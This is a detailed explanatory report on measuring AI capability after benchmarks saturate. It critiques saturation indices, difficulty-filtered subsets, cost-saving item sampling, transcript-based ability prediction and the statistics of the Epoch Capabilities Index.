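| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.0001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks change band, but their order stays the same. Across the whole sample, only 11 of 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band, although the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. Ignoring test size kept 23.3% in the same band, with a correlation of 0.88. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same band, again with a correlation of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues say most of the changes are to a neighbouring band, but in the table MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each drop three bands.

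The headline result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, depends partly on these choices. If the formula used the full test size, a 1,000-item benchmark would need a published index of at least 0.989 to stay in the high band. But MATH-500 is more saturated than TruthfulQA under either formula.

The square root also makes the index disagree with the usual test of significance. Akhtar and colleagues treat the top models as statistically alike if R is at most 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. By that standard, even the first and fifth models on Humanity's Last Exam are alike, since R is 1.23. Yet they are 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions, or 8.7 ordinary standard errors. The formula overstates the noise, and Akhtar and colleagues are right to describe the exam as separating models strongly.

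Using the full test size with the same bands wouldn't fix the index, because the bands suit the larger error of the square-root version. If five equally good models had independent errors, chance alone would put the first and fifth about 1.6 ordinary standard errors apart on average. That gives an index of about 0.07, so a test that could not separate the models would count as having low saturation. On a 1,000-item test, the square-root version gives the same models an index of about 0.92, which describes the test much better. Anyone using the ordinary standard error would need new bands, or could simply report the gap and its error.

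### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling, and stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. Their conference slides cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough in model design can end.

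The index measures only the first condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always reaches it and the second condition is always met. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, but that interpretation relies on the raw score.

Item difficulty can also make models cluster well below 100%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a formula in which an item separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. Items far too hard for every model separate them no better than items they all solve. If 79% of a test is easy for strong models and the other 21% is far too hard, they will all score 79%. They would also all score 79% if the remaining items had wrong answer keys, but then greater capability would not raise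 a future model's score.

A stagnated test may be worth keeping if its unsolved items are very hard rather than broken, because only the hard ones will become useful as models improve. Published scores don't show which kind they are, so somebody has to read the items that every model fails.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Saturation was high or very high for 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five, but the difference is not statistically significant. Even with 20 benchmarks in each group, the standard error would be about 15 points, which is larger than the 11.6-point difference.

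Akhtar and colleagues found a clearer link with age when they regressed the index on many benchmark properties at once. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, and citation counts no longer mattered once the regression included age. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation, but a close fit is easy to get with this many properties and only 60 benchmarks. A better test would be whether the regression can predict which new benchmarks will saturate.

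They suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test, which narrows the gaps between the models. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models. Either would make old tests more saturated, and a single snapshot of leaderboards isn't enough to distinguish them. The sample may also hide part of the trend, because the study required a current leaderboard, which abandoned old tests are less likely to have.

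The link with test size is partly built into the formula. With top scores of 95% and 92%, the index is 0.93 on a test of 100 items, 0.79 on 1,000 and 0.48 on 10,000. Larger tests measure small gaps more precisely, so the advice to build them is sound. But that advice follows from sampling statistics, and the regression adds little independent evidence for it.

The evidence that private test sets don't prevent saturation is very weak. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and their slides list private test sets among the things that do not prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 85%. The data are compatible with private test sets greatly reducing saturation, having no effect or even increasing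 it. Still, there is reason not to expect much protection, because secrecy prevents models from memorising the answers but doesn't stop them from getting better at the task.

Several other comparisons found no clear effect either:

- The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed set of options.
- The 16 multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than the 44 in English only, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49.
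- The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46.

Expert-written tests were less saturated, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated models after long use. Akhtar and colleagues warn that differences in the tests' ages may explain part of this. Experts also tend to write harder questions, so the advantage may come from difficulty rather than authorship. Expert authorship alone does not prevent saturation, because the study also classes MATH-500, which is saturated, as expert-written.

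All of these results rely on leaderboards that are updated irregularly and use different test setups. Developers also stop reporting scores on old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or MATH-500, and cautions that a developer may drop a test because of cost or marketing. A leaderboard without the newest models can make a test look more or less saturated than it is. Akhtar and colleagues also mistakenly list GPQA Diamond with 564 questions, although the subset has 198. Correcting the size would raise its index from 0.80 to 0.88 but leave it in the same band.

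### Measuring separation and headroom separately

It makes sense to use two numbers, since one can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) scores 158 benchmarks using the reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Its separation score combines the share of model pairs whose results differ enough to tell them apart with the gap between high- and low-scoring models. Its headroom score is mostly 1 minus the average result, weighted toward stronger models, plus a small allowance for how fast results are rising.

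Across the benchmarks, the scores for headroom and separation had a correlation of only 0.46. ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, scores 0.87 for headroom and 0.52 for separation. Tau2-bench Telecom, a test of customer support for a telephone company, scores 0.11 for headroom and 0.90 for separation. GSM8K is low on both, at 0.09 and 0.39.

The Tau2-bench result needs careful interpretation because Zhu and colleagues measure separation among all the models that report a score, while Akhtar and colleagues look only at the top five. A test can distinguish a cheap model from a flagship and still be unable to rank the flagships. Such a test is useful for choosing among cheap models but not for tracking the strongest ones.

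Zhu and colleagues also ignore test size when they decide whether two models differ. They count two models as different if the gap between them exceeds 2% of the distance between the best and worst results. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, that is about 0.3 points, or half a problem. Four models have HumanEval scores, and every pair counts as different. *Benchmark^2* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 2 points, which also ignores test size. For two models near 50%, a 2-point gap is 0.3 standard errors on 100 items and 2.8 on 10,000, but the threshold is the same for both.

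Zhu and colleagues' method ends by combining separation, headroom and popularity among capable models into one "health" score, with each weighted at about a third. In a check against outside opinion, tests still in use at the frontier averaged 0.605 and tests widely considered saturated averaged 0.225. Part of that difference is automatic, because popularity counts toward the score and also helped define the first group. The separate scores are more useful than the total for choosing a test.

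Evaluators who have results on every item can check how well a test separates models by repeatedly drawing new sets of items at random from the test and ranking the models again each time. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark in materials science, does this 10,000 times for five general-purpose models, and GPT-6 Astra comes first in 97% of the draws. This method needs no bands, and it accounts for test size and the fact that all the models answered the same items.

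*FrontierMat* also shows that a saturated test can hide large differences between models. Two Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older materials science test, but are 18.7 points apart on the new one. Part of that gap may arise because the new test rewards somewhat different skills, but a laboratory that relied on MaScQA would have had no reason to prefer either model. The general-purpose models all fail the same 129 of the new problems (39%), which leaves room for progress if those problems are sound.

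### When to revise or retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a test is valid and measures a clearly defined task, top scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. The worst case, according to their slides, is a saturated test with known faults, because people may believe that a question about models' abilities has been settled when it hasn't. This may be common, since 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had documented problems, such as contamination or wrong answers. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but the faults may not be the cause, because the faulty benchmarks were also older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9.

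Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide at the start what will trigger revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark, and to act once the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. Until then, makers can extend a test's life by adding more or harder items, updating it regularly and scoring different skills separately. The trigger should use the ordinary standard error or, preferably, the results on every item. The square-root version would have given a maker grounds to retire Humanity's Last Exam while its top five models were spread over 11 points.

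In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) list saturation as one of seven reasons to retire a benchmark. The others are contamination, unbalanced data, too many wrong answers in the benchmark, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and changes in what words or labels mean. They set no numerical thresholds and compare their criteria to case law, which develops through precedent.

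They also distinguish partial from full retirement. Makers can often repair a test by removing or resampling leaked or unbalanced items, or by correcting a small number of wrong answers. A test of an irrelevant task has to be retired entirely, because better items wouldn't make the task any more relevant. One of their examples is unscrambling words as a measure of reasoning.

A test that is saturated but sound usually doesn't need to be retired completely. Zhu and colleagues would demote such tests to basic sanity checks, and *EvalSafetyGap* notes that they can still serve as a coarse filter. A developer can run one on each new version of a model to check that nothing has broken, and a buyer can use it to rule out weak products. But it should no longer count towards a ranking of the strongest models, where it adds mostly noise.

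Test makers should be more patient with a stagnated test. If the items that all models fail are sound, the maker should keep them and add items of intermediate difficulty, which would separate current models while leaving room for later ones to improve. The maker should repair or remove any broken items.

Whoever retires a benchmark should publish the reasons, name an alternative and explain how to interpret old results. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend version numbers so that readers can see which edition produced a score. They also recommend an appeals process when a government or industry body decides to retire a benchmark, and propose that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired safety benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues warn that regulators often can't revise fixed lists as fast as the tests become outdated, so such a list would need frequent updates.

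A benchmark recommended as a replacement can also become outdated. In July 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues illustrated their procedure with a fictional retirement notice for the original SWE-bench that directed users to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified about seven months later.

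## Scores split by difficulty

When a benchmark's overall score stops separating the best models, most of its items may have become easy while the models still differ on the harder ones. Evaluators can check this by scoring easy and hard items separately. If the models do differ on the hard items, evaluators may not need a new benchmark.

### Examples from mathematics, physics and hacking

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) turns theorems from research papers into questions with a single exact answer. One question asks for a formula for the number of triangles in a certain family of graphs. The model reads the paper up to the theorem and must supply the missing result.

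The difficulty ratings are based on four older models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. A question is easy if three or four of them solved it, medium if one or two did, and hard if none did. The table shows how two models from the first half of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored on the 111 questions from computer science papers. The counts come from the published percentages, and DeepSeek-R1's medium score is its total minus its easy and hard scores.

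| Group | Questions | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 71.4% (10) | 100% (14) |
| Medium | 20 | 75.0% (15) | 60.0% (12) |
| Hard | 77 | 31.2% (24) | 11.7% (9) |
| All | 111 | 44.1% (49) | 31.5% (35) |

DeepSeek-R1 is ahead on the easy questions and o3 on the hard ones, but the evidence for o3's lead is much stronger. DeepSeek-R1's lead comes from four questions. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. On the hard questions, o3 leads by 15, or about three standard errors. On a larger set of 633 questions from mathematics papers, o3 solved 97.5% of the easy questions, 81.4% of the medium ones and 27.9% of the hard ones, so it has no general weakness on easy research mathematics.

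Which model leads overall depends on the mix of easy and hard questions as well as the models' scores on each group. Hard questions make up 69% of the computer science set, which is why o3 leads. If there were nine easy questions for every hard one, as in the earlier example, the same scores would put DeepSeek-R1 ahead by 91% to 67%.

CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, provides a split with current models. For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 questions that seven frontier models had solved in all five of their attempts, and scores models on the other 40. The last column of the table assumes each model would also solve the 30 removed questions.

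| Model | 40 hard questions | All 70 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 69% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 points on the hard subset and 15 on the full set. Both gaps come from the same 11 or so questions. Removing questions that every model solves makes the gap easier to see and the test cheaper to run, but it adds no evidence about which model is better. By the usual formula, the standard error of a difference between two models on 40 questions is up to about 10 points, so Astra's lead over Kimi is probably real, but its 11-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could be chance.

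Gains sometimes show up more clearly on easier items than on the hardest ones. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's hacking suite, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 49 points on easy challenges and 22 on hard ones, but showed no gain at the highest difficulty level. An evaluator who had kept only the hardest challenges would have seen no progress, so the difficulty of a hard subset has to match the abilities of the models being compared.

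### How the choice of items biases a hard subset

RealMath's hard group contains only questions that every model in the filter failed. CritPt v2 is much less strict and keeps a question in its hard subset if even one of 35 attempts failed. A question that each model solves 98% of the time has about an even chance of staying, since the chance that all 35 attempts succeed is 0.98³⁵, or 49%. The 40 "hard" questions may therefore include some that strong models nearly always get right.

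Both rules can distort comparisons between models used for the filtering and models that were not. Suppose models F and G can each answer 500 items on a 1,000-item test, and about 250 of those items are the same for both. An evaluator keeps only the 500 items that F fails. F now scores 0% and G scores about 50%, although they scored equally on the full test. Running F again won't help, because it still lacks the knowledge to answer those items.

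Humanity's Last Exam has this bias because its creators discarded questions that existing models could answer. This lowered the launch scores of the models used for filtering. Comparing one of those models with a later one exaggerates how much models have improved, because the creators didn't filter the questions against the later model.

The CritPt rule produces a weaker form of the same bias. All seven models in the filter solved all 30 removed questions, and they lose credit for them. A model outside the filter may have missed some of those 30, and those misses no longer count against it. Suppose an outside model solves 26 of the 30 removed questions and 20 of the remaining 40, while a model in the filter solves all 30 and 18 of the 40. The model in the filter leads on the full set by 48 to 46 out of 70, but the outside model leads on the hard subset by 50% to 45%.

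Leaving the filter models out of the final ranking removes the direct penalty. The RealMath comparison avoids it because neither o3 nor DeepSeek-R1 was among the four older models in the filter. A tested model can still be penalized indirectly if it is closely related to a filter model, because related models tend to fail on the same items. Choosing filter models from several developers, as Zhang, Petrui and colleagues did, spreads this indirect penalty more evenly.

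Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A CritPt question with a wrong key would almost certainly stay in the subset, because it would drop out only if the models gave that same wrong answer in all 35 attempts. Removing 30 good questions from a set of 70 multiplies the share of bad ones by 1.75. CritPt revised its questions for version 2, which lowers the risk. RealMath's reviewers discarded 7.5% of the computer science questions by hand before testing. Any faulty questions they missed are probably among the 77 hard ones, along with any based on theorems that were wrong in the original papers.

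An item can land in the hard subset because models failed it by chance, and scores on it then rise in the next run although no model has improved. More attempts per model reduce this effect. If four models each solve an item one time in five, all four fail a single attempt 41% of the time, but with five attempts each, all 20 attempts fail only about 1% of the time. The CritPt rule causes only a small rise. If models solve a question 98% of the time and it stayed in because of a failure, its success rate will be about 96% in the filtering runs and 98% afterwards.

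To remove this effect, evaluators can use the filtering runs only to choose the items, then test every model again. They should also keep the full set. GPT-6 Astra misses only about 11 of the 40 CritPt questions, so the subset will soon need filtering again, and readers can't compare scores from before and after each new filter. Publishing results for fixed difficulty bands of the full set avoids this problem.

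### Labels assigned by people

People can label difficulty before any model is tested, which avoids the biases of filtering. But their labels may not match what is hard for models.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The difficulty labels depend on how many reasoning steps a question needs. The 160 easy questions require finding one fact in a passage. The 182 medium ones require combining clauses or doing a calculation, and the 64 hard ones span several regulations or involve complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of the twelve models, so the labels did not match the order of difficulty for the other nine.

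Meaningless labels would have produced a steady decline in almost as many models. Three scores can be ordered in six ways, so about one model in six, or two of the twelve, would show a steady decline by chance. The labels may still be meaningful, because a score on 64 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, which could easily hide a small decline.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell the most, from 83.1% on easy questions to 68.8% on hard ones, and even this drop may not reflect difficulty. Pall's strict scoring rule requires an answer to match the stored one closely in wording or numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came tenth under this rule, with 76.1%, but first when another model judged whether the answers were correct, with 94.8%. The strict rule may have marked some of its correct answers to hard questions as wrong because of their form.

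The type of question predicted accuracy better than the number of reasoning steps did. The models averaged 67.2% on calculations and 91.5% on questions that ask whether two passages contradict each other, and they largely agreed on which types were harder. The high score on contradictions is less impressive than it looks, because "no" is the right answer to 53 of those 62 questions. Comparing two regulations takes a person effort, but a model can score 85.5% by always answering "no", a shortcut that a count of reasoning steps doesn't capture.

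Model results are a more direct measure of which questions are useful. If k of twelve models solve a question, it separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs of models. A question that six models solve separates 36 pairs, and one that eleven solve separates 11. Pall found that all twelve models solved 143 of the questions and no model solved 5 others, so 148 questions (36.5%) separated no models. The 134 questions that between four and nine models solved make up a third of the test but account for 68.9% of all separations.

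Items of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful for ranking those twelve models. The five items that none of them solved may still become useful for stronger models if the answer keys are correct.

Difficulty bands based on other models' results are usually a better choice than human labels, despite the biases that filtering introduces. Accuracy on RealMath's 633 mathematics questions fell steadily from the easiest band to the hardest for all three strong models examined. Human labels are useful when no suitable model results exist, but evaluators should check them against results before interpreting a split.

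### Small subsets chosen to save money

Evaluators also shrink benchmarks to save time and money. Unlike hard subsets, most of these smaller versions are meant to reproduce the score on the full test.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only 16 questions. The method first uses the results of 55 known models to estimate how hard each question is and which abilities it draws on. It then gives a new model one question at a time, updates its estimate of the model's abilities after each answer, and picks the next question that should most improve its predictions.

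After 16 questions, the method predicted the new model's scores on 112 tasks that the model hadn't attempted, with an average error of under 7 points. An average question from one table-debugging task costs 60 times as much to run as one about world religions. When the method also took these costs into account, it reached the same accuracy with 22,000 tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) instead of 141,000.

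An average error of 7 points is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but too large to compare the leading models. Asking many more questions helps only a little, since the average error was still between 5 and 6 points with 128 questions.

The method works because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. A single factor accounts for nearly 70% of the variation in the data. But Krumdick and colleagues chose their test models at random from the same collection as the known models, so the known models usually included similar ones. They also left out models that reason at length before answering. They checked one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks and saw no significant loss of accuracy, but one model is not enough to show that the method stays accurate on new kinds of models.

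Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested whether such methods work on stronger models. They compared 11 methods for predicting a full score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks and at least 84 models on each. In one test, they fitted the methods to a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted them to the weaker half and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods.

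| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT (representative questions plus IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (random sample plus correction) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression methods were the most accurate for models similar to those they were fitted on, but very inaccurate for stronger ones. A regression learns how the answers to 50 questions relate to the full score among the models it has seen. A stronger model solves questions that those models failed, so the relationship no longer holds. Even with 200 questions, the regression on a random sample was still off by 11.1 points for stronger models, while the plain average of a random sample was off by 2.0.

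Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger models. It starts from the new model's average on the random sample, then uses older models' results to predict how the new model would do on every question. It corrects the average if the unasked questions look easier or harder than the sampled ones. If the predictions are useless, the corrections tend to cancel out instead of pulling the estimate towards the old models. The benefit is modest. Doubling the random sample to 100 questions lowered the error for stronger models to 3.1 points, which is less than AIPW's error with 50.

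*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also found that, for models stronger than those used for fitting, a random sample beat every method except AIPW.

One random sample can be much less representative than another. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), random 5% samples of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, gave an average error of 5.1 points, with a spread of 2.2 between repetitions. The paper's method, BestRand, lowered the error to 3.9 and the spread to 1.1.

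More elaborate subsets can work well when the models change only gradually. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a deployed AI agent that answers questions about data. Its developers test each new version on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. The paper fits several methods to 287 earlier runs and tests them on 287 later ones. An adaptive test of 200 questions predicted the full score with an average error of 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 for a random sample.

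The team nevertheless chose a fixed subset because it was simpler to run. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal bands and took the middle question from each. With 100 questions, the error was 2.7 points, against 2.9 for a random sample. The subset also worked for five other families of agents without refitting. A subset like this is a good way to notice that an update has broken something, but it is less well tested for a new model that can do things no earlier version could.

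Even a perfect prediction of the full score can hide a gain on hard items, because the full score averages easy and hard items together. In the earlier example of 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, a subset that predicted both overall scores exactly would show the same misleading gap of 1.2 points. A random sample of 50 items would contain only about five hard ones, too few to measure performance on hard items separately.

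A better way to save money on such a test is to run all 100 hard items and a random 100 of the easy ones, which is a fifth of the questions. The evaluator keeps the full result on the hard items and can still estimate the overall score without assuming that the new model resembles older ones. Sampling the easy items gives that estimate a standard error of about 2 points.

### Predicting performance on hard items from easy ones

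When hard items are scarce, evaluators may still learn something from how models solve easy ones. A transcript records everything a model writes while working on a task, including its reasoning and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment to test whether transcripts of correct answers predict performance on harder items.

The researchers artificially saturated existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of models in the next. An item counted as easy if the three strongest earlier models had all solved it. The prediction methods could use only transcripts of correct answers to easy items, with at most 100 items per subject. The researchers then measured each newer model's true ability on the remaining, harder items.

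The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct transcripts for the same item and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. Comparisons between earlier models of known ability show how to convert these preferences into an ability estimate.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, a factor of 5.3. Squaring exaggerates the improvement. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3.

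The baseline is also easy to beat because it gives every new model the average ability of the earlier models, as if there had been no progress. A baseline built on the usual rate of improvement would have been harder to beat. In a more cautious analysis in the paper's appendix, squared error fell about 2.4-fold, with a plausible range from almost no improvement to 5-fold. The improvement was clear in coding and cybersecurity, where models take many actions, but uncertain in science and mathematics.

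The judges used more than the length or surface style of the answers, since methods based on those features did not clearly beat the baseline. Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning, and hiding it raised the squared error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many companies don't publish their models' full reasoning, which makes the method harder to use on the models that matter most. Still, with all reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline on coding for six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

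One example from the paper suggests that judges can reward the appearance of skill. Two models correctly answered a question about quantum mechanics, and the judge preferred the one that wrote out a derivation, without noticing a mathematical slip in it. Adding more transcripts did not always improve predictions and sometimes made them worse, as would happen if a judge kept repeating the same mistake.

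The most serious failure came in early 2025, when developers introduced many of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a simple logistic curve, that is the difference between solving an item half the time and solving it about 90% of the time. The squared error was 6.20 for these reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text only about halved the larger error, so the unfamiliar style of the transcripts can't fully explain it.

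Across all eight mathematics models of that half-year, pairwise judging did slightly worse than assuming no progress, with a squared error of 3.97 against 3.41. In the later tests, however, its error did not grow as the gap between new and old models widened. The method seems to work for models that are better in familiar ways and to fail when a new kind of training changes how they solve problems. An evaluator in early 2025 could have found the error only by running the new models on hard items.

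## Statistical scales that join many tests

A model from 2023 may have results on GSM8K and MMLU but none on CritPt, while a model from late 2026 may have the reverse. Comparing the two requires a scale that covers both sets of tests.

Two such scales are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of ability. METR's time horizon measures ability as the length of task that a model completes half the time. Both use item response theory (IRT).

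### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index treats each benchmark as if it were one large item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that makes scores flatten near a ceiling. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a steeper slope makes the score rise faster as ability passes that point. The log-odds of a score equal α(C − D), so we can use a score to calculate how far the model's ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty.

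Suppose model P has taken only an easy test, model R only a hard one, and model Q both. The table gives their scores, with log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% (0) | |
| Q | 88% (2) | 27% (−1) |
| R | | 73% (1) |

If we assume for now that both slopes are 1 and set the easy test's difficulty to 0, then P's ability is 0 and Q's is 2. Q's ability is one unit below the hard test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. R's ability is one unit above it, at 4. R is therefore 4 units ahead of P, although the two have never taken the same test. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, about 5% for P on the hard test and about 98% for R on the easy one.

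The result depends on the slopes. If the hard test's slope is 2, its log-odds change twice as fast, so Q is only half a unit below its difficulty and R half a unit above. R's ability is then 3, and its lead over Q falls from 2 units to 1. To find out which slope is right, an evaluator could give P the hard test. P should score 4.7% if the slope is 1 and 0.7% if it is 2, or about five right answers versus one on a 100-item test. Giving R the easy test would be no more decisive, because its predicted scores are 98.2% and 95.3%.

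Real data contain many more overlaps than the example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The problem in the example still affects new tests, because few models do well on them at first and most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

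The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If P were set at 130 and Q at 150, R would be at 170 with the gentler slope for the hard test and at 160 with the steeper one.

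Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an index of 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5, just as 22°C isn't 10% hotter than 20°C. The anchors have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to them.

The current version of the index generates thousands of sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes that are all plausible given the scores. A model's published index is its average across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this approach was chosen because it gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparison of models. Every set contains all the models, so an analyst can count how often one model comes out ahead of another, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

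### Why saturated tests stop helping

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of the table extend this example to the level of the best models in late 2026.

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
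|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models much better than WeirdML does when their ability is close to ARC-AGI's difficulty. But for models at 169 and 174 on the combined scale, the expected scores differ by half a point on ARC-AGI and by four points on WeirdML. A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with ability measures precisely within a narrow range and then saturates quickly.

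The index also assumes that scores become less noisy near 0% and 100%, but this offsets only part of the loss because the expected score flattens faster than the noise shrinks. Under the index's own formulas, ARC-AGI provides only roughly a hundredth as much information about a model scoring 174 as about one scoring 145. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, although it uses all the scores of each model it includes.

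A saturated benchmark can also distort the index, because the formula has no term for wrong answer keys. Suppose a test with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty has 6% wrong keys. A model with an ability of 174 would score about 94%, which the formula would convert to an ability of about 158. Scores on other tests would reduce this error, and the fit might offset some of it by estimating a gentler slope. Wrong keys still lower the estimates for the strongest models the most, because only their scores are close enough to the ceiling to be limited by it.

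### Current values and the case for the index

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record index of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record soon afterwards. However, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 5 points is roughly four months of progress. Smaller gaps should be read with caution, especially when the scores were published at different times. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart had Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at 169. Epoch AI updates its data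 periodically, and each new fit can change the score of every model except the two anchors.

Epoch AI argues for the index mainly on practical grounds. Joining about 40 benchmarks extends the record over years and allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same test. The index is also inexpensive because it reuses existing results and doesn't require human votes or new test runs. The calculation uses no release dates or training costs, so newer or larger models don't automatically rank higher. The resulting order still matches users' experience with the models.

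Agreement with users' impressions is a rather weak check, since the same benchmarks help to form those impressions. For a stronger check, Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the test group, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Combining many tests therefore seems to give a better forecast than a typical single test, at least for software tasks.

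Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies ability and that the index inherits most of its benchmarks' faults. For example, no method of combining the scores can detect that developers have trained their models to do well on the tests.

### One ability or several

The single number leaves out regular patterns in what different developers' models do well. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with the formula's predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different strengths. Epoch AI later found a second dimension in benchmark scores, after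 general capability, and called it "Claudiness".

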